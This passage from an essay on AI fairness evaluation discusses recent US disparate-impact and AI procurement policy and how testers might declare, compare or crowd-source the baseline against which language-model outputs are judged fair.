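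The federal government has moved away from outcomes as a standard. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The office argues that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that the threat of liability pushes employers toward racial quotas. In its view, unequal outcomes matter only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination, and an employer needs only a rational business purpose to defend a practice.

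The opinion does not change the statute or end lawsuits by individuals or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. On June 29, the EEOC had already rescinded its separate guidelines on affirmative action, which employers had relied on for almost 50 years, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). That decision did not make voluntary affirmative action plans illegal, as AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains, but employers can no longer cite the affirmative action guidelines in their defense.

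A separate order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to prioritize historical accuracy, which makes factual accuracy the baseline. Neutrality forbids developers to build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

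The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality favors one side of the dispute over correcting past disadvantage. The two principles can also conflict, since a model that rejects a false claim favored by one party may seem partisan. Neither principle determines how often a model should recommend a profession to members of D, because that is not a factual question.

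### Procedures for choosing a baseline

Even if no baseline is best for every question, people can still agree on how to choose one. The simplest procedure is to declare the baseline before testing, which prevents a developer from choosing whichever one produces the best score. GPT-4o mini, for example, looked fairer on politics than on religion when the baseline was parity, but less fair on politics than on religion when the baseline was population statistics. A developer who saw both results first could report the more flattering one. Rozado likewise recommends that designers be open about how they trade individual fairness against group fairness.

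A declared baseline may still be a poor one, and a developer can run private tests before announcing it. A vague promise to "treat all groups fairly" rules out almost nothing. A useful declaration names the groups, the response feature, the reference distribution and the largest acceptable gap. It should also explain why group membership is relevant or irrelevant to the task.

Testers can also report results against several baselines. This takes little extra work, because the same answers can often be compared with many baselines, and it lets readers who disagree about values each find the figure they need. Touileb and colleagues, for example, scored models against both an even gender split and official job statistics. But a developer still has to choose a baseline to train the model toward, and a long list of scores makes it easy for advocates to quote only the ones they like. Averaging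 the scores would not help, since moving closer to one baseline can mean moving away from another. The tester also decides which baselines to include, and readers may not notice the ones left out.

The most ambitious proposal is to let the affected people set the target. They may know about harms that developers overlook, and they have to live with the result. Anthis and colleagues recommend developing evaluations with users and other affected groups, but acknowledge that interviews and workshops can't cover every combination of population, use and attribute. They suggest using AI to extend the work, but this introduces the biases of the models used in place of people.

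It is also unclear who counts as affected. The users of a hiring tool are employers, but applicants have the most at stake, including those who never apply because they expect a rejection. If the user alone sets the target, as in Nizam and Davis's image generator, the user can choose to exclude a group.

Even a well-chosen panel may not have a collective preference. Suppose a third of its members rank parity first, then facts, then correction; a third rank facts first, then correction, then parity; and a third rank correction first, then parity, then facts. Two thirds then prefer parity to facts, two thirds prefer facts to correction, and two thirds prefer correction to parity. Whichever standard the panel adopts, a majority would rather have another. Neuman cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on this problem and adds that even a clear majority may impose serious burdens on a minority.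 A panel therefore needs limits that it can't vote away, such as protection from discrimination, and someone has to set those limits before it meets.
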